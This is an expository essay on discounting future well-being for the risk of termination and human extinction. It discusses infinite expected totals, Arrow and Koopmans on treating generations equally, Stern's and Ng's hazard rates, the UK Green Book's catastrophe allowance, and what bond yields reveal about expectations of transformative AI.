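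A declining hazard can also lengthen the agent's horizon indefinitely without making it infinite. Suppose the hazard at age t is 2/t. At age 50 it is 4 percent, and the agent can expect to live another 50 years, twice as long as if the hazard stayed at 4 percent. At age 500 the agent can expect another 500 years. This follows Lindy's law, under which expected remaining life is proportional to age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies the law to how long signals from alien technology might last. Hutter likes this kind of discounting because it doesn't require choosing a time scale in advance, and he suggests that people of a given age seldom plan for more years than they have already lived.

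### When the expected total is infinite

The agent with a 67 percent chance of living forever expects an infinite total from either 1 or 2 units a year. The standard theory treats these infinities as equal, although 2 units a year is better at every date. Economists have long had this difficulty with streams of payoffs that never end. Random termination removes it only if the agent's expected lifetime is finite.

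The agent with the hyperbolic survival curve has the same problem, even though every life it could lead is finite. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that being less than certain that the future is finite is enough to produce an infinite expectation. Someone who is sure that the hazard is constant also has an infinite expectation if they consider every rate between zero and some maximum equally likely.

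Many ordinary choices are unaffected, because the agent can ignore payoffs that its options have in common. If it must choose between 100 units now and 130 in ten years, its other payoffs cancel. Under the hazard that starts at 2 percent and declines toward zero, the 130 units are worth 111 now, so the agent waits. The difficulty arises when the difference between two options lasts forever, as with training that permanently doubles income.

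A positive rate of pure time preference, ρ, gives payoffs at time t the weight e^(−ρt), which makes the total finite as long as the payoffs have an upper limit. Ord calls this one of the standard motivations for pure time preference, but objects that pure time preference changes how we rank options even in finite cases. The total depends heavily on ρ. For 1 unit a year under the same declining hazard, it is 72 units if ρ is 1 percent and 676 if ρ is 0.1 percent.

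More importantly, the agent is no longer patient. It could stay patient by assuming that a hazard of 0.1 percent will always remain, which gives the same total of 676. That assumption is reasonable if there is evidence for such a hazard, but if the only reason for it is to make the sum finite, it amounts to pure time preference.

**Overtaking comparisons.** One stream overtakes another if its running total stays ahead from some date on. For a mortal agent, each payoff has the weight S(t). A stream of 2 units a year overtakes a stream of 1 unit a year immediately, and 20 years of training overtakes not training after about 44 years. The agent needs no pure time preference to make these comparisons.

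The agent with a 67 percent chance of living forever has to accept extreme sacrifices. It would give up a million units now for an extra 0.001 units a year for life, because the expected gain exceeds the loss after about 1.5 billion years. Under a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the same extra income would be worth 1 unit.

Overtaking also leaves some streams unranked. In Jonsson's example, if c is between 0 and 2, the running totals of an immortal agent's two options change places every period. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, propose discounting both streams by the same factor and letting that factor approach 1. This method favors the immediate stream if c is below 1 and the delayed one if c is above 1. The average payoff, 1, therefore exactly compensates for a delay of one period. For an otherwise immortal agent, the method amounts to adding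 a small constant hazard and letting it approach zero.

Jonsson notes that this method can rank any two streams that stationary policies produce in a finite decision problem. *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* suggests that in practice we may need to compare only such streams, since a brain with finitely many neurons can perhaps be in only finitely many states. But a hazard that declines forever takes infinitely many values, so a finite problem with fixed transition probabilities can't represent it. No explicit rule can rank every pair of endless streams while treating all dates equally and preferring any stream that is better at at least one date and worse at none. Jonsson and Voorneveld credit this result to Zame and Lauwers.

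Overtaking ranks streams but doesn't measure how much better one is than another, so it can't always settle choices between gambles. Ord measures these differences with the *hyperreal numbers*, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. He values 1 unit per period at ω, 2 units per period at 2ω, and a stream that lacks only its first unit at ω − 1. For the agent with the declining hazard, 1 unit a year is worth about 0.67ω + 6. For the agent with the hyperbolic curve, its value is infinite but grows only with the logarithm of ω, so it is worth less than even a one-in-a-million chance of receiving 1 unit a year forever. These values match overtaking's ranking wherever it gives one, so the agent still accepts the extreme sacrifices.

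**Bounded total utility.** An agent can instead limit how much any life is worth. The risk-averse agent described earlier values a lifetime total U at (1 − e^(−kU))/k, which never exceeds 1/k, so the expected value is finite at every hazard. The agent is still patient, but with k = 0.02 and 1 unit of utility a year, its hundredth year adds about 14 percent as much value as its first, and its thousandth adds almost nothing. Ord objects that bounded utility also makes us change our values even in finite cases.

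A bound doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a life that never ends, 1 unit a year and 2 units a year both add up to infinity, so both are worth exactly 1/k. The agent with a 67 percent chance of living forever therefore prefers 2 units a year only because of its 33 percent chance of dying. If it were certain to live forever, it would be indifferent between the two.

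## Treating generations equally when extinction is possible

Infinite totals make it hard for a single agent to rank its options. Economists have also used them to argue against treating generations equally, on the grounds that no planner can do so without contradiction if the generations never end. This argument doesn't assume that people born later matter less.

### Koopmans's argument as Arrow stated it

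In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) showed that a few simple postulates about preferences over endless consumption programs imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programs. Arrow (1995) applied this result to generations in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* and called it a "crushing answer" to the view that ρ should be zero.

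A utility stream is an endless list of utilities, one for each generation. According to Arrow, any consistent ranking of all such streams must favor earlier generations if it is *sensitive* and *continuous*. A sensitive ranking places one stream above another if it is better for at least one generation and worse for none. In a continuous ranking, a small enough change to a stream never reverses a strict preference.

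The reason is easiest to see with a strong kind of continuity, under which two streams also count as close if they differ only in the very distant future. Compare a stream of zeros with one that gives 1 unit to a single generation and nothing to the others. A planner who treats generations equally doesn't care whether the unit goes to the first generation or the thousandth. But the later that generation comes, the closer the stream is to all zeros. Continuity then implies that the stream with the unit is no better than all zeros, wherever the unit falls, which contradicts sensitivity. The planner can avoid the contradiction by giving the unit less weight the later it comes. Peter Diamond reached a similar contradiction in 1965 with a weaker kind of continuity.

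Arrow illustrates the point with an investment that only the first generation can make. Each unit it gives up produces α units for every later generation, forever. However small α is, the first generation's loss is finite and infinitely many generations benefit. So the first generation should keep investing until it has almost nothing left to live on.

Arrow expected the objection that no such investment exists. He answered that a suitable ranking should work for "any physically possible opportunity set," including unrealistic ones. He gave a second argument that doesn't depend on such an investment. If every generation can invest in ordinary capital and ρ is zero, then under Ramsey's theory each should save a share 1/θ of its income, where θ is the elasticity of marginal utility. Arrow cites estimates of θ of 1.5 or less, so people would have to save at least two thirds of their income.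 He called this the "weak Koopmans argument," and it rests on the intuition that nobody should have to save so much. He concluded that ρ must be positive and very tentatively suggested 1 percent.

Koopmans may not have wanted his work used this way. Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that his 1960 paper was about an individual consumer. He gave that consumer an endless future to avoid "complications connected with the advancing age and finite life span," so his argument left out the possibility of termination. When he wrote about generations, in 1965, he professed "an ethical preference for neutrality" between them.

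### A lottery over people who may never live

Chichilnisky and colleagues reintroduce the possibility of extinction. They begin with William Vickrey and John Harsanyi's *original position*, in which someone chooses a policy without knowing which member of society they will be. With n people, the chooser has a 1/n chance of being each of them, so the best policy is the one with the highest average expected utility. The equal chances follow from the philosopher Patrick Suppes's principle that exchanging two people's prospects should never change which of two policies is better, because if one person had more weight than another, some exchange would change the ranking.

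This lottery is impossible when the number of people is infinite, because equal chances of selection can't add up to 1. They add up to infinity if each person's chance is positive, and to zero if each person has no chance.

The remedy is to equalize each person's chance of selection *given that their generation comes to exist*. If generation t has nₜ people and survival probability S(t), each of its members gets the chance S(t)/N, where

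N = Σ S(t)nₜ.

Dividing by S(t) gives 1/N for everybody, whenever they are born, where N is the expected number of people who will ever live. The lottery exists if and only if N is finite.

Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal had already derived extinction discounting from such a lottery in their 1979 book on exhaustible resources. They assumed that all generations were the same size, that each lived for one period, and that policy couldn't affect population or the risk of extinction. Chichilnisky and colleagues let generations differ in size and, in an extension, let policy determine how many people each contains.

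They also need two assumptions about utility. The first is that every person's utility lies between a fixed minimum and maximum. Without it, the total could be infinite even when N is finite. For example, if the chance of survival halved with each generation while utility per person doubled, generations of equal size would each add the same expected amount. Unlike the earlier bound on an agent's total utility, this bound applies to each person's life, so a generation doesn't count for less because many earlier ones lived well.

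The second assumption is that never existing has a utility of zero. Any other number would give the same ranking if population and hazard are fixed, as with the value of termination, d, for a single agent, but the number matters when policy can change the population. A generation of 400 people with 4 units each has a higher total than one of 200 people with 7 units each, by 1,600 to 1,400. If nonexistence were worth 2 units instead, only utility above 2 would count, and the smaller generation would have the higher total, by 1,000 to 800.

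With these assumptions, the planner in the conditional original position maximizes the expected value of

W = (1/N) Σ S(t)Uₜ,

where Uₜ is the total utility of generation t if it exists. This is extinction discounting, and ρ is zero.

### An example with three generations

Suppose the first generation is already alive and there can be at most two more.

| Generation | Chance that it exists | People if it exists | Expected people | Each person's chance of selection | Same chance, given existence |
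|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 400 | 240 | 0.12% | 0.20% |

The expected number of people is 500, so each person's conditional chance is 1/500. The third generation has the most weight, 48 percent, because its size more than makes up for the chance that it won't exist.

The first generation can build a sea wall that would cost each of its members 6 units and give each member of the third generation 2 units. The total cost is 600 units. The total benefit is 800 if the third generation exists, or 480 on average given the chance of extinction, so the planner shouldn't build the wall. If the wall gave each member of the third generation 3 units instead, the average benefit would be 720, and the planner should build it.

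The planner can also calculate the result one history at a time, without discounting anyone. In 40 percent of possible histories, the third generation never exists, so the 2-unit wall helps no one and produces a net loss of 600. In the other 60 percent, it produces a net gain of 200. The average is a loss of 120, the same as 480 minus 600. Within each history, a unit counts equally whoever receives it, and the 0.6 appears only when the planner averages over histories.

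The conditional lottery is a little strange, because nobody can give every living person a 1/500 chance in every history. The chances would add up to 20 percent if only the first generation lived and 140 percent if all three did. They add up to 100 percent only on average. With finitely many possible people, a more natural lottery gives the same ranking. Each of the 700 possible people gets one ticket with an equal chance of being drawn, and a ticket is blank if its holder's generation never exists. A blank ticket is worth zero, so the expected value is Σ S(t)Uₜ divided by 700 instead of 500. This version doesn't work with infinitely many possible people, because the equal lottery it needs breaks down there.

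### What the theorem gives up

Under the theorem, the planner can rank every possible assignment of bounded utilities to people if the hazard and the generation sizes give a finite N. The theorem does not cover futures in which N is infinite, including the endless and certain future that Koopmans assumed.

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, compare this with a well-known way around Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. Majority rule can produce cycles if voters may have any preferences. But with an odd number of voters, it gives a consistent ranking if the options lie on a line, such as from left to right, and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favorite.

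The restriction on futures is easier to defend than it looks. Arrow himself asked only for a ranking that works in any *physically possible* situation, and an endless future isn't physically possible if extinction is certain to come eventually.

But eventual extinction doesn't guarantee that N is finite. Chichilnisky and colleagues consider the condition easy to meet once the population stops growing, as long as there is some risk of extinction at distant dates, however small. As with a single agent's expected lifetime, this is correct if the hazard stays above a fixed positive level, but it may not hold if the hazard keeps falling toward zero. N is also infinite if the population grows forever at a rate above the hazard.

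The planner still treats generations equally, in that each person counts equally if they exist. The theorem doesn't refute Koopmans, since a ranking with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 does favor earlier generations in his sense. The ranking also has the demanding kind of continuity, because promising a unit to the thousandth generation is close to promising nothing when there will probably be no one to receive it.

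### How much the present must still sacrifice

A finite sum can still require a large sacrifice from the first generation. Arrow's one-time investment illustrates this, with equally large generations that each have an income of 100 and a marginal utility that halves whenever consumption doubles. Each unit invested gives every later generation 0.03 units. The first generation should invest 31 of its 100 units if the hazard is 2 percent per generation, and 97 if it is 0.1 percent.

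Extinction discounting therefore answers Koopmans's logical argument but does little to answer the weak one when the hazard is low. Arrow's remedy is not much better. In the model with ordinary capital, a return of 5 percent and θ = 1.5 imply that people save 67 percent of their income when nothing is discounted. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year lowers this to 65 percent, and Arrow's ρ of 1 percent lowers it only to 53 percent. Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that cheaper renewable energy and other new technologies have reduced the sacrifices climate policy requires. This may be true, but it doesn't affect the general result about saving.

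Arrow proposed another way to limit these sacrifices. He thought that a generation, like a person, may care more about itself than about others, while giving all later generations the same, lower weight. However, each generation controls only its own saving, so it has to guess what the next one will do with what it inherits. Arrow argued that, at least for a common type of utility function, the resulting path of saving is roughly what a constant discount rate would produce, so an economist looking at it might infer a pure time preference that no generation has.

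### Dictatorship of the present

In 1996, Chichilnisky objected that discounted sums are a *dictatorship of the present*. A ranking is such a dictatorship if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is some date after which no change to either stream can reverse the preference. In a *dictatorship of the future*, changes to early generations cannot reverse the preference.

Extinction discounting is a dictatorship of the present by this definition. Suppose generations are equally large, the hazard is 10 percent per generation, and each generation's utility lies between 0 and 1. If one policy gives the first generation half a unit more utility than another, and the two are otherwise equal through the 29th generation, no later difference can reverse the planner's preference, because the utilities of all later generations, weighted by their probability of existing, add up to less than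 half a unit.

This is less objectionable than its name suggests. The cutoff depends on the choice, and it moves to the 51st generation if the difference is only 0.05 units. Every generation falls within the cutoff for some choice, so each can decide the outcome of at least one. The distant generations in the example also have little weight only because they are unlikely to exist, with the 30th having a 5 percent chance.

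The objection is stronger if humanity might survive forever. The theorem assumes that S(t) falls to zero, and Chichilnisky and colleagues justify this by citing dangers such as the brightening sun. But the sun would not wipe out a population that had already moved elsewhere. If the population is constant, even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving forever makes N infinite.

They offer a mixed formula for this case. With probability 1 − ω, humanity eventually dies out, and the planner uses the extinction-discounted sum. With probability ω, it never does, and the planner considers only the utility levels that keep recurring in the long run. The formula avoids both kinds of dictatorship, but it does not preserve the equal treatment of generations that the theorem was meant to secure.

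Suppose ω is one half and a later generation has a 10 percent chance of existing if humanity eventually dies out. That generation is certain to exist if humanity survives forever, so its total chance of existing is 55 percent. Its weight in the discounted sum is only 0.05, against 0.5 for the first generation. Even after dividing each generation's weight by its chance of existing, each member of the later generation counts for less than a fifth as much as someone alive now. With this formula, Chichilnisky and colleagues can treat generations equally or allow for endless survival, but not both.

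### Whether the equality is only nominal

A skeptic may doubt that a planner who uses weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 treats generations equally. Suppose a second planner is certain that all three generations will exist, but gives them those unequal weights because of their dates. The two planners agree about every sea wall, so it may seem too charitable to say that only one of them treats generations equally.

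But like the two agents in the opening example, the planners would disagree if survival were guaranteed. The first would build the 2-unit wall, and the second would still refuse. The first planner's weights also don't depend on when people live. If there were a 60 percent chance that anyone lived on a remote island today, this planner would give the islanders a weight of 0.6 as well.

Some inequality remains in hindsight. If the first planner refuses the wall and the third generation is born after all, its members have lost 800 units to save their ancestors 600. They can reasonably regret the decision, but it was a fair bet that turned out badly, and the planner would have made the same bet with the islanders.

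A more serious difficulty for extinction discounting is that other ways of discounting also treat generations equally. In 2008 Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber studied a planner who treats all generations equally but also wants to avoid catastrophes. This planner prefers a likely small loss to an unlikely large one, even if the expected losses are the same. They found that this preference can produce substantial discounting even when the probability of extinction is infinitesimally small. This happens because, as with the single agent averse to risk about the length of life, extra utility does the most good in short histories, and only the early generations live in those.

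In the three-generation example, suppose every life is equally good and the value of an extra unit of utility halves with every 200 additional people in the same history. The unit is then worth an eighth as much in a history with all 700 people as in one with only the first 100. The weights on the three generations become 1, 0.47 and 0.20. The planner now rejects even the 3-unit wall, although swapping the utilities of any two people in a history would still make no difference.

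This result is odd because a planner who fears extinction does less for the people it threatens. Chichilnisky and colleagues avoid it by maximizing the expected utility of one person chosen by lottery, which makes the planner risk-neutral about the total. Their survival weights therefore depend on risk neutrality as well as on treating generations equally.

*Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2015) compares a model whose planner has pure time preference with one whose planner has none but is averse to risk about total utility. Either model can explain the same economy if pollution carries no risk of collapse.

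### If people can affect the risk of extinction

The theorem is subject to a similar proviso, since it treats the hazard as exogenous. Chichilnisky and colleagues described extinction in 2018 as "perhaps partly subject to human influence," but the 2020 theorem leaves that influence out. Mejean, Pottier and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, argue that climate change may lead to extinction. The choice may then be between present consumption and the existence of later generations.

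A policy that changes S(t) also changes N, which makes the formula for W misleading. Suppose everyone in the three-generation example has 10 units of utility, and a new policy raises the third generation's chance of existing from 0.6 to 0.7. The expected number of people rises from 500 to 540, and expected total utility from 5,000 to 5,400. But W, which is expected total utility divided by the expected number of people, stays at 10, so a planner who recalculated N for each policy would see no benefit in making extinction less likely.

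The lottery with 700 tickets doesn't have this problem, because the number of tickets stays the same and fewer of them are blank, so the expected value rises from 7.1 to 7.7. Mejean and colleagues use a family of rules called *number-dampened utilitarianism*, which multiplies average utility by a factor that depends on population size. The planner maximizes average utility if the factor is constant, so the extra 40 people add nothing. If the factor is proportional to population, the planner maximizes total utility and those people add 400 units.

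## Which hazard public policy should use, and how large it is

A planner who uses extinction discounting needs an estimate of how likely extinction is, and the theorem behind the method doesn't supply one. British government documents have allowed for catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year in one case and 1 percent in another. Most of the gap arises because the figures cover different hazards. It is easy to confuse the risk that a person dies, the risk that a project fails, and the risk that humanity becomes extinct.

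Three hazards can end the benefits of a clinic. A patient may die of unrelated causes, which ends that patient's benefit from treatment. The clinic may close because a new drug makes it obsolete, which ends its benefits for everyone, but the townspeople can still use the bridge next door. Extinction ends the benefits of the clinic, the bridge and everything else. It is therefore the only one of the three hazards that belongs in a discount rate for all public projects.

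### Why the death rate is the wrong hazard

Suppose 1 percent of the town's residents die each year and the same number are born. In 100 years almost none of today's residents will be alive, but the clinic, if it is still open, will treat 100 patients as before. A planner who discounts at the death rate would count them as 37, even though births will have replaced everyone who died.

Economists have nevertheless used death rates for this purpose. Freeman and Groom (2026), in their independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* for the British Treasury, quote a 1987 argument by Erhun Kula. Kula argued that because each member of the community discounts future utility by the probability of not being alive to enjoy it, society should discount at the average death rate, which he put at 1.18 percent for 1975. His premise is correct for Yaari's consumer, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because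 people's reasons for discounting their own later lives are not reasons for discounting the lives of their successors.

Personal mortality does belong in a person's own plans. Cropper and Sussman (1990), in *Valuing Future Risks to Life*, calculated what an 18-year-old man would pay now to reduce his risk of dying at 65. With 5 percent interest and fair annuities, he would pay 7.4 percent of what he would pay at 65 for the same reduction. Interest alone would lower the figure to 10.1 percent. The rest of the discount reflects his 73 percent chance of reaching 65, based on the mortality of white American men at the time.

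If a safer road will also protect a person's descendants, then in Cropper and Sussman's model he values their benefit at what they would be expected to pay for it, discounted at the rate at which he would trade his own consumption for a bequest. His own chance of reaching 65 is the wrong weight for that benefit.

Even if a government cared only about people alive today, a constant discount rate would represent its view badly. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, points out that a rate can roughly track the replacement of the present population for 90 or 100 years, but that nearly everyone has been replaced by then. At 1 percent a year, a benefit in year 200 counts for about a third as much as one in year 100, although neither reaches anyone now living. A government that cares less about people not yet born could instead give them all the same lower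 weight.

### Stern's 0.1 percent and Ng's objection

The *Stern Review*, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, used the hazard of extinction. Its lead author, the economist Nicholas Stern, rejected pure time preference between generations and discounted utility at 0.1 percent a year to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. At that rate, humanity has a 90 percent chance of lasting another century and a 37 percent chance of lasting a millennium.

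The economist Yew-Kwang Ng objected that this rate is at least ten times too high. At 0.01 percent, the chance of survival is 99 percent over a century and 90 percent over a millennium. The table compares the two rates with the 1 percent that death rates suggest, for a benefit of 1,000 units of well-being.

| Yearly hazard | Effective horizon | Present value if 100 years away | Present value if 500 years away |
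|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 990 | 951 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 905 | 606 |
| 1% | 100 years | 366 | 7 |

The choice between Stern's rate and Ng's hardly matters for a sea wall that will last a century. It matters in full only for benefits that continue as long as humanity does. One unit a year of such a benefit is worth about 1,000 units in total at Stern's rate and 10,000 at Ng's. Using the death rate instead makes a large difference within a century and makes a benefit 500 years away almost worthless.

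A planner who thinks annual hazards of 0.01 percent and 1 percent are equally likely should average the present values they give, as with any unknown hazard. The benefit 500 years away is then worth 479 units.

For natural hazards, even Ng's upper limit looks too high. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a hazard of around 0.0001 percent a year. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, which would be practically impossible at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, although we could observe this record only if we had survived.

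Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses have no such record. Humanity had a 92 percent chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945 if the yearly hazard was 0.1 percent, and a 99 percent chance if it was 0.01 percent, so our survival is only weak evidence about which rate is right. Mintz-Woo agrees with the astronomer Martin Rees that past experience is no guide to technological dangers. Stern and Ng therefore disagree mostly about dangers that people have created, for which any estimate of the hazard is a judgment.

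Mintz-Woo defends Stern's figure as typical of writers who worry about extinction, and reports that some estimates of the risk are as high as even odds by 2100, citing Rees. But in the sentence that Freeman and Groom quote, Rees writes about the chance that our present civilization will reach the end of the century "without a serious setback," and a serious setback could be much less severe than extinction.

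Mintz-Woo also wrongly equates even odds of extinction over a century with a rate of 0.42 percent a year. That rate implies only about a one-in-three chance, and even odds would require about 0.69 percent.

### The Green Book's 1 percent

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* is the British government's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of public projects. HM Treasury's supplement to it, *Discounting* (2026), explained the 3.5 percent discount rate that applied in February 2026. Growth in consumption accounted for 2 percentage points, pure time preference for 0.5 and "catastrophic risk," written L, for 1.

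The supplement described L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters unconnected with the project. L also included a small premium because projects tend to have higher returns when incomes are high. If L were purely an extinction hazard, humanity would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century, which is higher than the chance Rees gave of a serious setback.

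The figure of 1 percent dates from the 2003 edition. Freeman and Groom trace it to four sources. Three, including Kula, used personal mortality, and the fourth, by David Newbery, used the perceived risk of the end of mankind. The 2003 definition also covered new technology that makes a project obsolete, so the same figure was used for all three hazards.

This affected how the government valued lives. The February guidance discounted health benefits at only 1.5 percent, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. L made up two thirds of that rate. At that rate, a year of life saved 50 years from now counted for about half as much as one saved today. With pure time preference alone, it would have counted for 78 percent as much.

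For projects lasting more than 50 years, HM Treasury asked for a second calculation that removed the 0.5 percent for pure time preference, citing Stern's ethical objection to it. This calculation kept the 1 percent for catastrophe, which is ten times Stern's figure.

Freeman and Groom recommended splitting L into its components, deducting the risk of obsolescence from a project's expected benefits and excluding individual mortality from the discount rate. They also pointed out that the risk of a disaster people survive has the opposite effect on the rate from the risk of extinction.

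Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in the coming year, and a government can store 100 units of grain for next year. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the store is worth 99 units on average, which is a reason to save less. If it would instead leave everyone alive but so poor that each unit is worth twice as much to them, the store is worth 101 units on average, which is a reason to save more.

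Freeman and Groom therefore recommended subtracting 0.5 percentage points for rare disasters such as deep recessions. They kept L at 1 percent but treated it as a premium for the risk that a project will bring its largest benefits when people are already well off and need them least. This figure is a compromise between the roughly 0.5 percent that their welfare models could justify and the 1.9 percent suggested by market data.

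Projects whose benefits are largest in bad times, such as pandemic preparation, would get a premium of −0.5 percent instead. The total discount rate would be 3 percent for most projects and 1.5 percent for these.

HM Treasury changed the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, and the University of York (2026) reports that the government lowered the headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. Freeman and Groom recommended this rate, with no separate allowance for human extinction. Leaving out that allowance matters little for most projects, because adding Stern's 0.1 percent would lower the value of a benefit 30 years away by only about 3 percent.

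### A discount rate or explicit probabilities

For benefits more than about 125 years away, Freeman and Groom would replace the standard discount rates with an explicit analysis of welfare, because small errors in a rate compound over time. Even for nearer benefits, philosophers disagree about whether to use a discount rate.

Mintz-Woo defends a positive utility discount rate as a summary of probabilities. As a sample, he calculates one for climate policy:

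| What could make climate policy irrelevant | Chance by 2100 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from causes other than climate change | about 10% | 0.10% |
| People leave Earth and settle elsewhere | about 1% | 0.01% |
| People stay but are shielded from the climate, for example under domes | about 1% | 0.01% |
| Total | | 0.12% |

Only the first row gives a hazard of extinction. In the other two, people survive but the policy stops mattering, as when a clinic becomes obsolete. The extra 0.02 percentage points would therefore be wrong for a hospital, or for research that would still be useful on another planet. Mintz-Woo accepts that the rate depends on the policies being compared.

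The philosopher John Broome would rather list the possible futures, give each a probability and calculate the expected value, which makes the reasoning visible and easier to adjust. Mintz-Woo agrees that a full list would be ideal, but prefers a rate because the analyst then doesn't have to decide how bad extinction is.

That is an advantage, but a list of probabilities can have it too. If policy can't affect the hazard, the value of extinction doesn't affect the choice between policies under either method, just as the value of termination doesn't affect a single agent's choices when the agent can't change its own hazard.

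Derek Parfit also objected that a discount rate misrepresents our moral view, because it treats remote harms as less important when they are only less likely. Mintz-Woo replies that a present value is only a weight for making decisions and implies nothing about how much a future person matters. This is right in principle, but in practice the Green Book's L supports the worry about transparency. Freeman and Groom found that after 23 years it still contained extinction, mortality and obsolescence "in unspecified quantities."

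Broome also argues that discounting makes judgments depend absurdly on when the judge lives. People living before Julius Caesar would have had to consider his wars worse than the far deadlier World Wars, only because his came sooner. Mintz-Woo answers that those people could not know whether anyone would be alive in the twentieth century, whereas we do know.

His answer depends on the size of the hazard. At 0.1 percent a year, a death 2,000 years from now counts about 14 percent as much as a death now, which is a reasonable allowance if the danger is real. At 1 percent, one death in Caesar's time would outweigh 500 million in the twentieth century. Only someone nearly certain that humanity would be gone by the twentieth century could defend that.

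Tarsney has no strong objection to a discount rate for catastrophes that are exogenous and roughly constant, but thinks very few risks meet both conditions. Even the danger from asteroids depends partly on economic growth and technology, which policy can affect. Nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are better examples of exogenous hazards, but are so unlikely that they would justify only a negligible rate.

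However, whether a hazard is exogenous depends on who is choosing. A country's policy on nuclear weapons may change the risk of nuclear war, but a town's decision to build a clinic won't. The town can treat that risk as given, so its exogenous hazard may be much larger than Tarsney's negligible rate. Tarsney's objection is strongest for choices that could affect the whole world, including climate policy, which is his subject.

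The requirement that the hazard be constant is harder to avoid. Tarsney says it would be an obvious mistake to prevent the loss of one limb in 100 years if doing so meant losing 1,000 lives a million years from now, yet any discount rate that stays above some positive level requires such choices if the second date is late enough. If humanity faced a constant hazard of 0.1 percent, the choice would be correct, because there would almost certainly be no one left to save. But we have no idea what the hazard will be in the distant future, and if it falls quickly enough, those lives could matter a great deal.

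Mintz-Woo's estimate covers the period to 2100, and he extends it beyond that only tentatively. For later dates, explicit survival probabilities are safer than a single rate.

Mintz-Woo and Tarsney also disagree about whether a discount rate should limit what the present generation must sacrifice. Mintz-Woo thinks a low rate based on probabilities may help. Tarsney would compare costs and benefits without discounting, decide how much sacrifice morality requires, and then do as much good as possible with that amount. His approach is clearer, since the chance of extinction has nothing to do with how much one generation owes another. A hazard of 0.1 percent would also do little to reduce the sacrifice, as Arrow's saving example showed.

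### Counting a catastrophe twice

Both methods undervalue future benefits if an analyst counts the same danger twice. Suppose a climate model includes a 5 percent chance that warming will wipe out humanity within a century. The analyst then adds a discount rate of 0.1 percent, taken from an estimate that extinction from *all* causes has a 10 percent chance over the same period. A benefit 100 years away gets a weight of 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86, although the chance that anyone will be alive to receive it is 0.90. Mintz-Woo avoids this by limiting his first row to causes other than climate change.

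The error is worse if the policy would prevent the warming, because the discount rate is then based on a fixed level of danger, even though the policy is meant to reduce that danger.

Uncertainty about a policy's effects can also be counted twice. The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that institutions may reasonably give each generation the main responsibility for itself, since distant people are harder to help and the results are less certain. Tarsney answers that climate models already include a policy's costs and the uncertainty about its effects, so discounting for the same reasons would count them twice. He adds that the distant benefits of climate policy are often more certain than the near ones. Even strict limits on emissions would probably do little within 50 years, while fairly modest limits are likely to prevent substantial harm within 150.

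Governments that base their discount rates on bond yields run a similar risk. If investors fear extinction, the yields may already reflect it.

### Interest rates as evidence of expected extinction

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that an expected extinction should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who think they may not be alive in 20 years have less reason to save for that date, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. In the formula r = ρ + h + θg, each percentage point added to the hazard rate h raises r by one percentage point. Freeman and Groom use the same reasoning to say that a risk of extinction raises the risk-free rate.

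Chow and colleagues apply this to advanced AI, which some people expect to cause extinction and others expect to cause very rapid growth. Either belief should make people save less, because they expect either to die before they can use their savings or to be rich enough to need them less. Long-term real interest rates should therefore be high if investors think either outcome is likely soon. Chow and colleagues concluded from the rates at the time that investors expected neither outcome soon.

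Their main evidence concerns growth. Using inflation-linked bonds and growth forecasts from many countries, they found that long-term real interest rates are higher where people expect faster growth. The extinction half of their argument is less well supported, because the evidence for it is less direct and includes studies that link the fear of nuclear war to lower saving.

In a later test, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. According to a standard model of asset prices, this means investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, including extinction, less likely. The data can't separate these explanations. The result counts against the idea that each release made investors more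 afraid of extinction, but it doesn't refute the theory that such fear would raise rates.

Bond yields cannot settle the dispute between Stern and Ng. According to Freeman and Groom, the real yield on 30-year British government bonds was about 2.2 percent in June 2026. They consider growth of 1 to 1.75 percent and values of θ from 1 to 1.5 plausible, so growth could account for 1 to 2.6 percentage points of the yield. That leaves between −0.4 and 1.2 points for extinction, pure time preference and saving against survivable disasters combined. This range is too wide to detect a hazard of 0.1 percent or to distinguish it from one of 0.01 percent.

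A much larger expected hazard would be easier to detect. If investors generally believed that humanity had a 5 percent chance of dying out each year, the same yield should be around 7 percent. But if only a minority believed this, they might have little influence on the yield. They could profit only by borrowing now and spending the money before extinction, and lenders limit how much anyone can borrow without collateral. Fear of a disaster that people would survive also pushes yields down, which could hide some fear of extinction.

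## When the agent can change the hazard

A sick man deciding whether to have an operation can't take his risk of death as given, because the operation is meant to lower it. When a choice changes the chance of survival, two agents that agree about every dated payoff can still disagree about what to choose.

Suppose an agent receives 1 unit of well-being a year for as long as it lives. It has a rate of pure time preference ρ and faces a constant hazard h, so in continuous time a unit at time t has the weight e^(−(ρ + h)t). Adding up these weights over all future dates gives the value of the agent's life:

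V = ∫₀^∞ e^(−(ρ + h)t) dt = 1/(ρ + h).

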